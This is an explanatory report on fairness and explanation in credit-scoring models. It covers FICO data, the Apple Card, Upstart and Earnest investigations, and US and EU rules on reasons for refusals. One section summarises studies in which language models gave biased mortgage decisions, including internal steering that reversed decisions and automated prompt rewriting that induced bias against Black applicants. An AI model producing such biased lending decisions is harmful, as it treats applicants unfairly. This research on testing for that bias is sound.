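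A lender using such a model might therefore be able to give clear reasons to well-educated city dwellers but only much weaker ones to everyone else. Part of this pattern may be an artefact of the formula, which tends to class a prediction as readable when the logistic regression gives a high probability of having a bank account. Rural and less educated people probably have lower probabilities.

Plain logistic regression is also a weak benchmark, since a readable model can use curves instead of fixed weights. The best-known test of such models uses data that FICO released for a public contest in 2018, covering roughly 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a home equity credit line. The task was to predict whether they would fall seriously behind on payments within two years. A team from Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University entered a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and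 lets a user inspect every step. It performed about as well as neural networks. Both kinds of model typically classify between 70% and 75% of these borrowers correctly.

That result may not apply to other lending. FICO had already condensed the credit reports into 23 inputs, one of which was an estimate of risk, so much of the hard work was done before the contest began. About half of the borrowers in the data repaid badly, a far higher share than in an ordinary loan portfolio. A lender with thousands of raw variables might gain more from a complex model. The contest still shows that a lender cannot assume a readable model will be less accurate.

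### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still reach different decisions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models each make 250 mistakes among 1,000 applicants, so both are 75% accurate. They agree about everyone if they make the same mistakes, but disagree about 500 people if none of their mistakes overlap.

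Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one other model of nearly the same accuracy. Discrepancy is the largest share whose decision would change if the lender switched to a single one of those models. Ambiguity is at least as high as discrepancy because it counts everyone affected by any of the models, and different models can affect different people.

Blattner and Nelson's XGBoost model predicted default about as well as VantageScore, but the correlation between the two sets of predictions was only 0.76, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some of the difference may come from comparing a score with a probability, which are on different scales. The correlation does not show how many people would fall on opposite sides of a lender's cutoff, but people near the cutoff are the most likely to be affected.

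For an applicant near the cutoff, the outcome may depend on which of several equally good models the lender happened to choose. This resembles the luck of being assigned a strict or lenient loan examiner, except that one model applies to every applicant at that lender. Readable models have the same problem, since two logistic regressions that use different variables can disagree. When several models are equally good, the lender may also be able to choose one that is easier to explain or has a smaller disparity without losing accuracy.

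### When a regulator should insist on a simple model

To avoid being deceived by a complex model, a regulator could allow only models that it can read in full. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) sets out mathematically when such a rule would do more harm than good. In its analysis, a lender designs the model and a regulator can take in only a limited amount of information about it. The lender's aims differ somewhat from the regulator's. For example, the lender might care less about a racial disparity.

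Requiring a simple model prevents the lender from hiding anything, but it sacrifices useful predictions. Blattner and colleagues show that this requirement is inefficient when the bias caused by the conflict of interest is small compared with the uncertainty about who will default. A 2023 revision of *Unpacking the Black Box* adds the condition that the best possible model must be sufficiently complex. A regulator would lose little accuracy by requiring a readable model on data like FICO's, where such a model does about as well as a complex one, but the loss might be substantial on the Taiwanese card data.

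The alternative is to allow complex models and audit them. Blattner and colleagues argue that many explanation tools suit this poorly because they try to summarise a model's average behaviour as faithfully as possible, which uses up the regulator's limited attention where the lender has no reason to misbehave. A targeted audit would focus on areas where the lender's and regulator's interests are likely to conflict, such as unnecessary refusals or racial gaps. When they applied this approach to consumer lending data, complex models with targeted audits performed better than fully transparent models.

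The argument depends on the regulator knowing where the conflict lies and having the power to investigate it. It also concerns what the regulator can find out, so an applicant whose lender passes such an audit may still not know why she was refused.

### Language models as underwriters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much harder to trace than a random forest. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that these models are also usually worse at predicting default from tables of financial data. Lenders are more likely to use them to extract information from documents and pass it to a conventional model.

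Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) designed the experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* to test how language models respond to race, and did not expect banks to hand mortgage decisions to an off-the-shelf chatbot. The models treated Black applicants worse than otherwise identical white ones. The main results come from GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, but a version of the paper from August 2025 reports similar patterns across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

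GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants with average credit scores at a rate 8.5 percentage points lower than otherwise identical white applicants. Among applicants with low scores, the gap was 13.3 points. The interest rates it recommended for Black applicants were also 35 basis points higher on average, which adds about $875 in the first year on a $250,000 loan. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's for the same chance of approval.

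Bowen and colleagues got these results by stating the applicant's race outright, which a real lender's system would not normally do. But disparities also appeared when they gave only a name associated with one race, or a city with a larger or smaller Black population.

They also tested the model on real loans. When the model was not given the borrower's race, the racial gap in its recommended rates disappeared after they adjusted for credit risk. When it was given race, it recommended higher rates for Black borrowers, although Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, so repayment did not justify the model's use of race.

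The gap in interest rates shrank to 14 basis points when the prompt included an instruction to "use no bias". *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) compares a short prompt with a longer one that adds financial details, such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The longer prompt generally produced smaller racial gaps in rates.

Tripathy and Buckmann, researchers at the Bank of England, ran a similar test in 2026 and found no such gap. They gave Gemma 3, a Google model whose internals outsiders can inspect, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white. The model approved both groups at the same rate, and the main findings held for two other models, from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. All three were small models from 2024 or 2025. Since the two teams used different models and prompts, their different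 results do not show that newer language models are fairer in general.

Tripathy and Buckmann also found a numerical trace in Gemma 3's calculations of whether an applicant's name was Black or white. The trace grew stronger through most of the model's 48 layers of calculation. They measured the average difference between the two groups at a given layer, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the model's calculations for individual applicants. At some layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions they tested.

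The effect ran mainly in one direction, which was reversed in Alibaba's model. An artificial push this large does not show that race affects ordinary decisions. But the researchers also produced bias by more practical means. They used another language model to rewrite the prompt until Gemma 3 disadvantaged Black applicants, without ever asking for a biased result. A lender that tested only the original prompt would have missed this weakness.

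Bias can also enter before anyone makes a lending decision. *MortarBench* (2026) tests language models on mortgage paperwork, including bank statements. The researchers added incoming payments that were identical except for the sender's name, and checked whether seven models classed them as coming from abroad. The models did so for 15.7% of payments from people with English names. The rate was far higher for non-English names, though it fell to 52.9% for Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names when the researchers rewrote them in the Latin alphabet. The gap was even larger for company names. A lender might ask applicants who receive such payments for extra documents, and a test that compared only final approvals could miss the problem.

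## Apple Card, Upstart and Earnest: three lenders examined from inside

Researchers who study credit models often rely on public records, simulations or unnamed lenders. In three American cases, outsiders examined how a named company made its decisions. A state regulator investigated Apple Card, a law firm tested the online lending platform Upstart by agreement with the company, and a state attorney general investigated the student lender Earnest.

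### Apple Card and the couples with different limits

Apple launched its credit card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who got the card and how much they could borrow. That November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was 10 times his wife's and that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction", according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm, Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

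Before US fair-lending rules changed in 2026, a lender could break them in two ways. It could treat people differently because of a characteristic such as sex (disparate treatment), or it could use a neutral rule that disadvantaged one group without sufficient justification (disparate impact).

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, found no evidence that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, discriminated against women, either deliberately or in effect (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). The Department analysed Goldman's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, a statistical method that compares people while adjusting for other differences between them. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Goldman also explained its decision about each person who had complained of discrimination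 to the Department, citing lawful factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments.

Couples who shared their money often assumed they would get the same limit, but Goldman assessed each spouse's credit record separately. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Apple Card also did not let customers add an authorised user, someone who can spend on the account without a credit check, so a spouse who wanted the card had to apply alone.

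Despite this finding, women may still have received lower limits than men on average. Adjusting for credit history treats a short history as a legitimate reason for a low limit, even if a woman's history is short because the couple put every loan in her husband's name. The Department acknowledged that credit records often reflect past discrimination. It did not publish average limits for women and men, so readers cannot tell how much the limits differed before the adjustment.

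The Department was more critical of how Goldman dealt with its customers. The law required reasons only for a refusal, so Goldman did not have to tell a customer why her limit was low. Goldman could explain its decisions when the regulator asked, which suggests that the complexity of its model was not the reason customers went without explanations.

Customers also had to wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit. After the complaints on Twitter, Goldman looked again at the files of Hansson's and Wozniak's wives, raised their limits to match their husbands' within days, and dropped the waiting period for everyone.

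In June 2020 Goldman and Apple introduced a programme that gave some refused applicants a list of steps, such as reducing their debts, and promised them a card if they completed those steps. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. Apple's website also began to describe the data Goldman used. Neither change gave approved customers the reason for their particular credit limits.

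### The approval figures that Upstart supplied

For a few months Goldman also looked at some applicants' past purchases of Apple devices, hoping to approve people with little or no credit history. It stopped because the data did not make its decisions more accurate. Upstart built its business on a machine-learning model that uses borrowers' education and employment as well as their credit records. Partner banks and investors fund the loans.

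In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gave Upstart a no-action letter. This meant that CFPB staff did not then intend to recommend action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The CFPB stressed that the letter did not endorse Upstart's methods. In return, Upstart agreed to compare its model with a hypothetical traditional model that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning.

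The CFPB published the results in 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model. The average annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan including certain fees, was 16% lower on approved loans. Approvals rose by between 23% and 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Upstart's model approved applicants with FICO scores between 620 and 660 about twice as often as the traditional model did.

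Upstart produced these figures itself and the CFPB did not replicate them, but Upstart announced them with the words "According to the CFPB". The comparison changed both the data and the statistical method, so it cannot show which change caused the difference in results. Because the traditional model was hypothetical, the figures do not show what would have happened to these applicants at any real bank. The published highlights also omit how often the additional borrowers defaulted.

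### A complaint about colleges

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for loans through Upstart than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. After talks with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, it agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, the firm would examine whether the model disadvantaged any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative could predict equally well.

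Upstart changed how it used education data before the testing began. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by their graduates' income instead. It also adjusted for lower graduate incomes at colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for all such colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above average overall. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so its results do not show whether the original one harmed anyone.

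The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. It measured gaps in approval with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 75%. The firm investigated further whenever a ratio fell below 90%.

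In Relman Colfax's second report (2021), the ratio was below 90% for Black applicants but not for women, older people or the other racial and ethnic groups the firm tested. The public version omits the exact figures. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the gaps were below the firm's threshold for further investigation. In its 2024 announcement, *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, the Student Borrower Protection Center overstated this result by writing that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

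No individual input to the model appeared to act as a stand-in for race, but the firm could not rule out that the model combined several inputs into such a stand-in.

The New York regulator had compared women and men with similar credit records, but Relman Colfax deliberately did not adjust for credit records when it measured approval gaps. A lender may be able to replace even a legitimate credit factor with another that predicts about as well and excludes fewer Black applicants, and adjusting for the original factor would hide that possibility.

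Upstart's 2019 figures could be correct despite the gap. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, while a new model approves 50% and 38%. Both groups gain, but the new model's adverse impact ratio is still only 76%. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called such gaps an industry-wide challenge resulting from decades of racial inequality.

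### How to search for a less discriminatory model

Under the legal test that Relman Colfax applied, a lender with a sound business reason for using a model might still have to replace it if another model met the same need reasonably as well with a smaller disparity.

To look for one, the firm removed some of the inputs, adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, and trained it again. It then measured the new model's accuracy and approval gaps, and repeated this with other combinations. The models never used race. The firm used estimates of applicants' race, based on their surnames and where they lived, only to compare the results.

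In an invented example, a lender's model uses payment history, debts, income and college. The lender retrains it without some of these inputs. A higher error score means the model's predictions are less accurate.

| Inputs | Error score | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| Without income | 125 | 60% | 51% | 85% |
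| Without college | 104 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Without income or college | 140 | 60% | 57% | 95% |

Removing college halves the gap and reduces accuracy only slightly, perhaps because the other inputs already contain most of the same information. Removing income as well reduces accuracy much more. With four inputs, the lender could test all 15 combinations, but twenty inputs allow more than a million, which is why Relman Colfax used an automated search to choose which to test.

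An alternative model that helps one group can hurt another. The firm would reject a model that created a large new disparity, but not one that made a trivial difference. For example, it said it might accept a model that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 68% to 88% while lowering the ratio for women from 99% to 98%.

Relman Colfax's third report (2022) describes two alternatives to the model Upstart was using. Both improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and one of them, Model 4, brought every group's ratio to at least 90%.

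| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either alternative would have brought it more fees at its partners' expense. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model was right about everyone, but it and both alternatives predicted more defaults than occurred on loans from 2017 and early 2018. Because of the selective labels problem, the estimates also leave out the profit from people the models would refuse but who would have repaid.

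Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted default as well as Upstart's own model did. Upstart's error score also covers early repayment, which reduces the interest investors receive. Model 4 wrongly classified fewer reliable borrowers as likely defaulters, but it also failed to identify more of the people who would default, and lending to them could have left them worse off. Upstart updated its model before Relman Colfax finished its analysis, so the firm recommended using the same method on later versions.

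### How much accuracy a fairer model may lose

Upstart and Relman Colfax disagreed about whether a model like Model 2 was accurate enough. A model's error score depends partly on which loans are used to test it. Relman Colfax calculated that if Upstart's model were tested on a different set of loans, its average score would have about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the original. The firm argued that since Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it adopted its model, it could also accept an alternative that scored up to 10 points worse.

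Upstart instead compared models on the same sets of loans. Suppose its existing model scores 90, 100 and 110 on three sets, where higher scores are worse, and an alternative scores 95, 105 and 115. Each model's score varies by 20 points across the sets, but the alternative is 5 points worse on every set. Upstart would count this as a real loss of accuracy, while Relman Colfax would consider the difference too small to rule out the alternative.

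Upstart's method is better for telling which model is more accurate, because a set of loans that is hard to predict affects both models. It does not show whether the difference matters to the business. The firm's method does not fully show this either, because its margin depends on how much testing the lender does. The firm had used five test sets, while Upstart used at least 15. On that basis, the firm put the margin closer to 5 points, which Model 2 would only just have met.

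Relman Colfax also trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative scored 8.9 points worse than the simplified model on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans made in early 2019. This suggests that small differences in testing may not last once a lender uses a model. The evidence is limited, because the firm had used data from the later period to choose the alternative's inputs.

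Upstart and Relman Colfax never agreed about trading accuracy for fairness. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart said its business depended on investors who were highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that a lender that insists on no loss of accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, because it has designed its existing model to do as well as possible on its chosen measure, and that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

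Upstart adopted nearly all of the firm's other recommendations. It also said its own search methods could substantially reduce disparities, a claim the firm did not verify. In 2022 the firm knew of no court decision on how much accuracy a lender must give up in comparable circumstances.

### Earnest's college data and inaccurate reasons

Education data were also at issue in Massachusetts, where the attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). The terms are in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which takes the place of a court order, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

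According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate among borrowers from an applicant's college. Someone who had never missed a payment could lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points in this way. Earnest stopped using the rate in September 2017.

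Applicants couldn't see how the model worked, but it wasn't especially complex, since Earnest's staff had chosen its inputs and weights by hand. Until 2018 underwriters could overrule it, with no written policy on when to do so. An underwriter could, for example, offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. The Office alleged that similar applicants sometimes got different results. It also alleged that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the later model would have repeated the faults in those decisions.

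Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents, without considering whether they could repay.

The Office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. The company's policy required its compliance officer to receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion met fair-lending rules, but the officer never received any.

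Earnest also allegedly gave some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. Employees who turned down an application chose up to three reasons from a menu that left out some of the education factors the models used. When the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used software to generate reasons, but the software sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out the reason without any insight into how the model had produced its result.

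An inaccurate reason for denying a loan can be worse than none. If a lender tells an applicant that she has too much debt when it actually rejected her because of her college, she may spend months paying off the debt with no reason to suspect a mistake.

Earnest agreed to stop using college default rates, college rankings and the immigration rule. It also agreed to test its models every year, use interpretable models for underwriting, and make sure it could check every reason it gave. The $2.5 million went to the state, which may pass some of it to consumers but does not have to. The settlement does not include figures for how many people lost loans, paid more or received inaccurate reasons, so the extent of any harm is unknown.

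### What applicants could have found out for themselves

In each case, the examiner could see far more than the people who had applied for credit.

| Lender | What the examiner used | What an applicant could see |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Records of nearly 400,000 applications, several thousand pages of documents and written answers, interviews | Their own limit and credit reports, and their spouse's if the couple compared them |
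| Upstart | Applicant and loan data, a close copy of the model, tests on Upstart's own systems | The application questions, and the loan offer or refusal notice |
| Earnest | Company policies, internal messages, details of the models and refusal menus | The loan offer or refusal notice, which might give an inaccurate reason |

Hansson could compare two decisions, which is more than most applicants can do, but he could not tell from them whether Goldman treated women differently in general. Even a couple who compared their full credit reports would not have known how much weight the bank gave to each difference. The student borrowers' group made a more systematic comparison, and Upstart changed its model afterwards, but the group could not have measured the approval gap across all applicants from outside the company. An Earnest applicant who received an inaccurate reason could not have discovered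 this without the company's internal records.

The two state authorities used their legal powers to investigate, while Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax examine its model. Relman Colfax suspects that many other companies would have refused. Even with Upstart's cooperation, the firm had to set up elaborate safeguards for confidential data, which made its tests much slower than a company's internal testing or a regulator's confidential review.

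The firm, Upstart and the two advocacy groups jointly urged governments to give approved researchers secure access to lending data. They also called for public records of individual car loans, credit cards, personal loans and student loans, like those that exist for mortgages.

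## Giving reasons for a refused loan in the United States and Europe

Most people who are refused a loan have no regulator or monitor to examine the lender's files for them. In the US, they get an adverse action notice, and its usefulness depends on how the lender chose the reasons it lists. The European Union gives people a broader right to information about automated decisions, and its highest court has only recently settled how much a credit-scoring company must reveal.

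### What a US lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender to give a refused applicant its specific reasons, or to tell her how to get them. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her. It has a similar duty when it closes someone's account, worsens the terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, which implements ECOA, the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

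The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rules, requires the lender to give reasons that accurately describe factors it actually considered, without leaving out a principal one. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. If software scores an application and an employee then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

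A lender does not have to tell an applicant how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. If the age of her car lowered her score, the lender must disclose that, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lawful notice can therefore give her the reason without explaining why it should count, which is the complaint Selbst and Barocas describe.

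Many applicants also receive a second list under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and, usually, up to four factors that lowered it. This list does not satisfy ECOA, because the score may be only one part of the decision. For example, someone refused because of a low income could receive a list that mentions only card balances and missed payments.

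Congress added the notice requirement in 1976 to discourage lenders from discriminating, to help applicants learn how to improve their credit, and to let them spot mistakes and have them corrected. The most useful reason to give can depend on the purpose. An applicant can change her card balance, for example, but a factor she can't change may be the one that exposes discrimination.

### Complex models and two withdrawn circulars

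In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the agencies that enforce consumer-finance law, the CFPB took the position that lenders may not use a model if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its results. Failing to understand their own model was no defence. Lenders could use software that estimates the reasons for a model's results after the fact, but only if they could check the accuracy of those estimates, which the CFPB warned might be impossible for some models.

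According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), issued a year later, a lender may not tick the closest reason on the sample forms' checklist of common reasons when the real one is missing. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of business or goods. Earnest's staff allegedly chose substitute reasons from an incomplete menu, which is the mistake the circular describes.

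The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said it wanted to issue guidance only where guidance was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting its enforcement to what the law strictly required. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

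Withdrawing the circulars did not change the duty, because they only applied existing law to new technology. The official interpretations of Regulation B still require accurate reasons and still bar lenders from ticking the nearest reason on a form. Neither rule makes an exception for complex models. But applicants lost the regulator's explicit statement of how the rules apply to such models, and the regulator became much less likely to enforce them. Other agencies and the states can still enforce them. Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest two months after the withdrawal.

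### The 2026 rule and the lawsuits against it

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, effective 21 July, that removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the "effects test", the legal name for judging a neutral practice by its effects. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and placed restrictions on lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, including intentionally using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race or sex.

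The rule did not change lenders' duty to give notice. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which is sharply critical of the changes, lists adverse action notices among the provisions that remain untouched.

But an accurate notice may now be less useful to an applicant. Suppose a lender tells her that the default rate among graduates of her college counted against her. Under the old rule, she could challenge this factor without proving intent if it disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Now she would need evidence that the lender meant to discriminate, which a refusal notice is unlikely to contain.

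She may still be able to bring a disparate-impact claim under other laws. The Fair Housing Act allows such claims over mortgages, and some state laws allow them over other loans, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws.

The legal dispute is about what Congress meant in the 1970s. The CFPB argues that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, has no language permitting claims based on effects alone. NCLC answers that Regulation B had recognised such claims since 1977, and that Congress amended ECOA several times without objecting. Consumer advocates told the CFPB that discrimination would become much harder to challenge as lenders turn to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

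Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule, and neither concerns the notice duty. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first on 27 May 2026 in Washington, DC. Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that tested Upstart's model. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog that expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from NCLC, which represents them.

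### One applicant and three leading reasons

Regulation B requires a lender to give its principal reasons for refusing a loan but does not prescribe one method of finding them. To see how much the choice of method matters, suppose a lender awards points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 120. A woman applies and gets 110. The table for this invented example compares her with the average approved applicant and with the nearest one, the approved applicant whose points differ least from hers.

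| Factor | Her record | Her points | Average approved applicant | Nearest approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | Two | 20 | 55 | 20 |
| Share of card limit in use | 52% | 35 | 48 | 35 |
| Age of oldest account | Four years | 25 | 36 | 40 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | One | 30 | 34 | 30 |
| Total | | 110 | 173 | 125 |

She scored 63 points below the average approved applicant, and late payments account for 35 of those points. By this comparison, late payments are the main reason for the refusal.

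The approved applicant most similar to her also has two late payments and uses as much of his card limit. He got the loan because his oldest account is twelve years old, which earned him 15 more points. On this comparison, she was refused only because her credit history is short.

The lender could also look for the smallest change that would have got her the loan, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the scorecard gives 45 points instead of 35 to people who use less than half of their card limit. She owes $5,200 on a card with a $10,000 limit. Paying off slightly more than $200 would bring her to exactly the 120 points she needs, so by this method the leading reason for the refusal is her card balance.

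All three answers are true, and all three are based on the same scorecard and the same record. A lender that uses only four factors could avoid the problem by listing every one that lowered her score. A lender with hundreds of inputs has to leave most of them out, so the method it uses to choose among them determines which ones the applicant hears about.

Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average among all applicants. It may use another method if the results are substantially similar. Comparing her with the one nearest person resembles the comparison with people who barely passed, but the result depends heavily on who that person is. If most people who barely pass have no late payments, comparing her with their average would put late payments back at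 the top of the list.

Reporting only the smallest change would be riskier for the lender, because it would omit the late payments, which a court might well consider a principal reason.

### What a counterfactual can leave out

Which change is smallest depends on how one measures size. Paying down the card is easiest for someone with $200 to spare, but someone without it may find it more realistic to wait for an old late payment to drop out of the two-year window. The lender also doesn't promise to approve her if she makes the change. Its model, its cutoff or her other circumstances may have changed by the time she applies again.

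Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes counterfactuals from "actionable recourse", which is limited to changes that a person can make. A 55-year-old might learn from a counterfactual that the lender would have approved him at 50. He cannot become younger, but he could use this to challenge the decision as age discrimination. Advice about recourse might be to cancel some credit cards, which is more practical, but if he received only that advice, he would not learn that his age had counted against him. A lender that tells applicants only what they can change may therefore withhold information they need to contest the decision.

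### Reasons from a model without a points table

On a scorecard, each factor has its own points. In a model built from decision trees, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so the lender has to divide their combined effect between them. A common solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

Suppose a refused applicant's risk score is 30 points higher than an approved applicant's, and the two differ only in late payments and card use. Software replaces her details with the approved applicant's, one at a time, and records how far the score falls each time.

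| Order of replacement | Fall due to late payments | Fall due to card use |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, then card use | 20 | 10 |
| Card use, then late payments | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 5 |

The two averages add up to the full 30 points. But they still depend on which approved applicant supplied the replacement values.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows that the main reason for a refusal can change depending on which successful applicants the refused person is compared with. It uses simulated credit records and a realistic model of the same family as XGBoost. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her missed payments contributed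 most to her worse score. When she was compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, her use of credit became the largest factor. Because the records are simulated, the example doesn't show how often this happens to real applicants.

Sudjianto and Burakov also separate the reason for a refusal from the evidence that someone will default. Suppose people who match an applicant in every respect except card use have a 10% chance of default, and taking her card use into account raises the estimate to 20%. Her odds of default rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of that factor, about 0.81, is the "conditional weight of evidence" that her card use provides:

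*W* = log(odds with the factor known) − log(odds without it)

This measure may help a credit analyst judge the applicant's risk, but it would be a poor way to choose reasons for a notice. If two entries in her file record the same missed payment, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both get a weight of zero. A lender that chose reasons by this measure could leave out the missed payment, even if that was why it refused her the loan.

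### Checking that the stated reasons are accurate

A lender that uses explanation software also needs to know whether the explanations match what the model did. Researchers call this faithfulness and measure it in several ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

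Sufficiency measures how well the result holds up when the model receives only the stated reason. Comprehensiveness measures how much the result changes when the stated reason is removed. Infidelity checks whether the importance assigned to each input correctly predicts how the score changes when the inputs change.

A hypothetical model shows how the first two can conflict. It predicts a 20% chance of default for an applicant with nothing adverse in her file. A late payment on a card or a loan raises this to 70%, and late payments on both raise it no further. Heavy card use adds 20 percentage points. The applicant has all three problems, so the model predicts a 90% chance of default.

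| Stated reason | Prediction with only this problem | Prediction with this problem removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late card payment | 70% | 90% |
| Heavy card use | 40% | 70% |

The late card payment scores higher on sufficiency because, on its own, it keeps the prediction closer to 90% than heavy card use does. Heavy card use scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the prediction by 20 points. Removing the late card payment does not change the prediction, since the late loan payment is still there.

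Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone who picks a measure of faithfulness should justify it by what the explanation is for. They apply this to a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. The procedure ranks possible sets of reasons by their average contribution, calculated with a version of the Shapley value. The purposes and legal form of the notice support some of the bank's choices but do not settle others.

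This makes the CFPB's withdrawn advice to validate explanations harder to follow than it looks. A lender could choose the measure on which its explanations score best. It would have less room to do so if it chose the measure and the comparison group in advance and recorded both, so that an auditor could recalculate the reasons.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main source of rights over automated decisions in the EU. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

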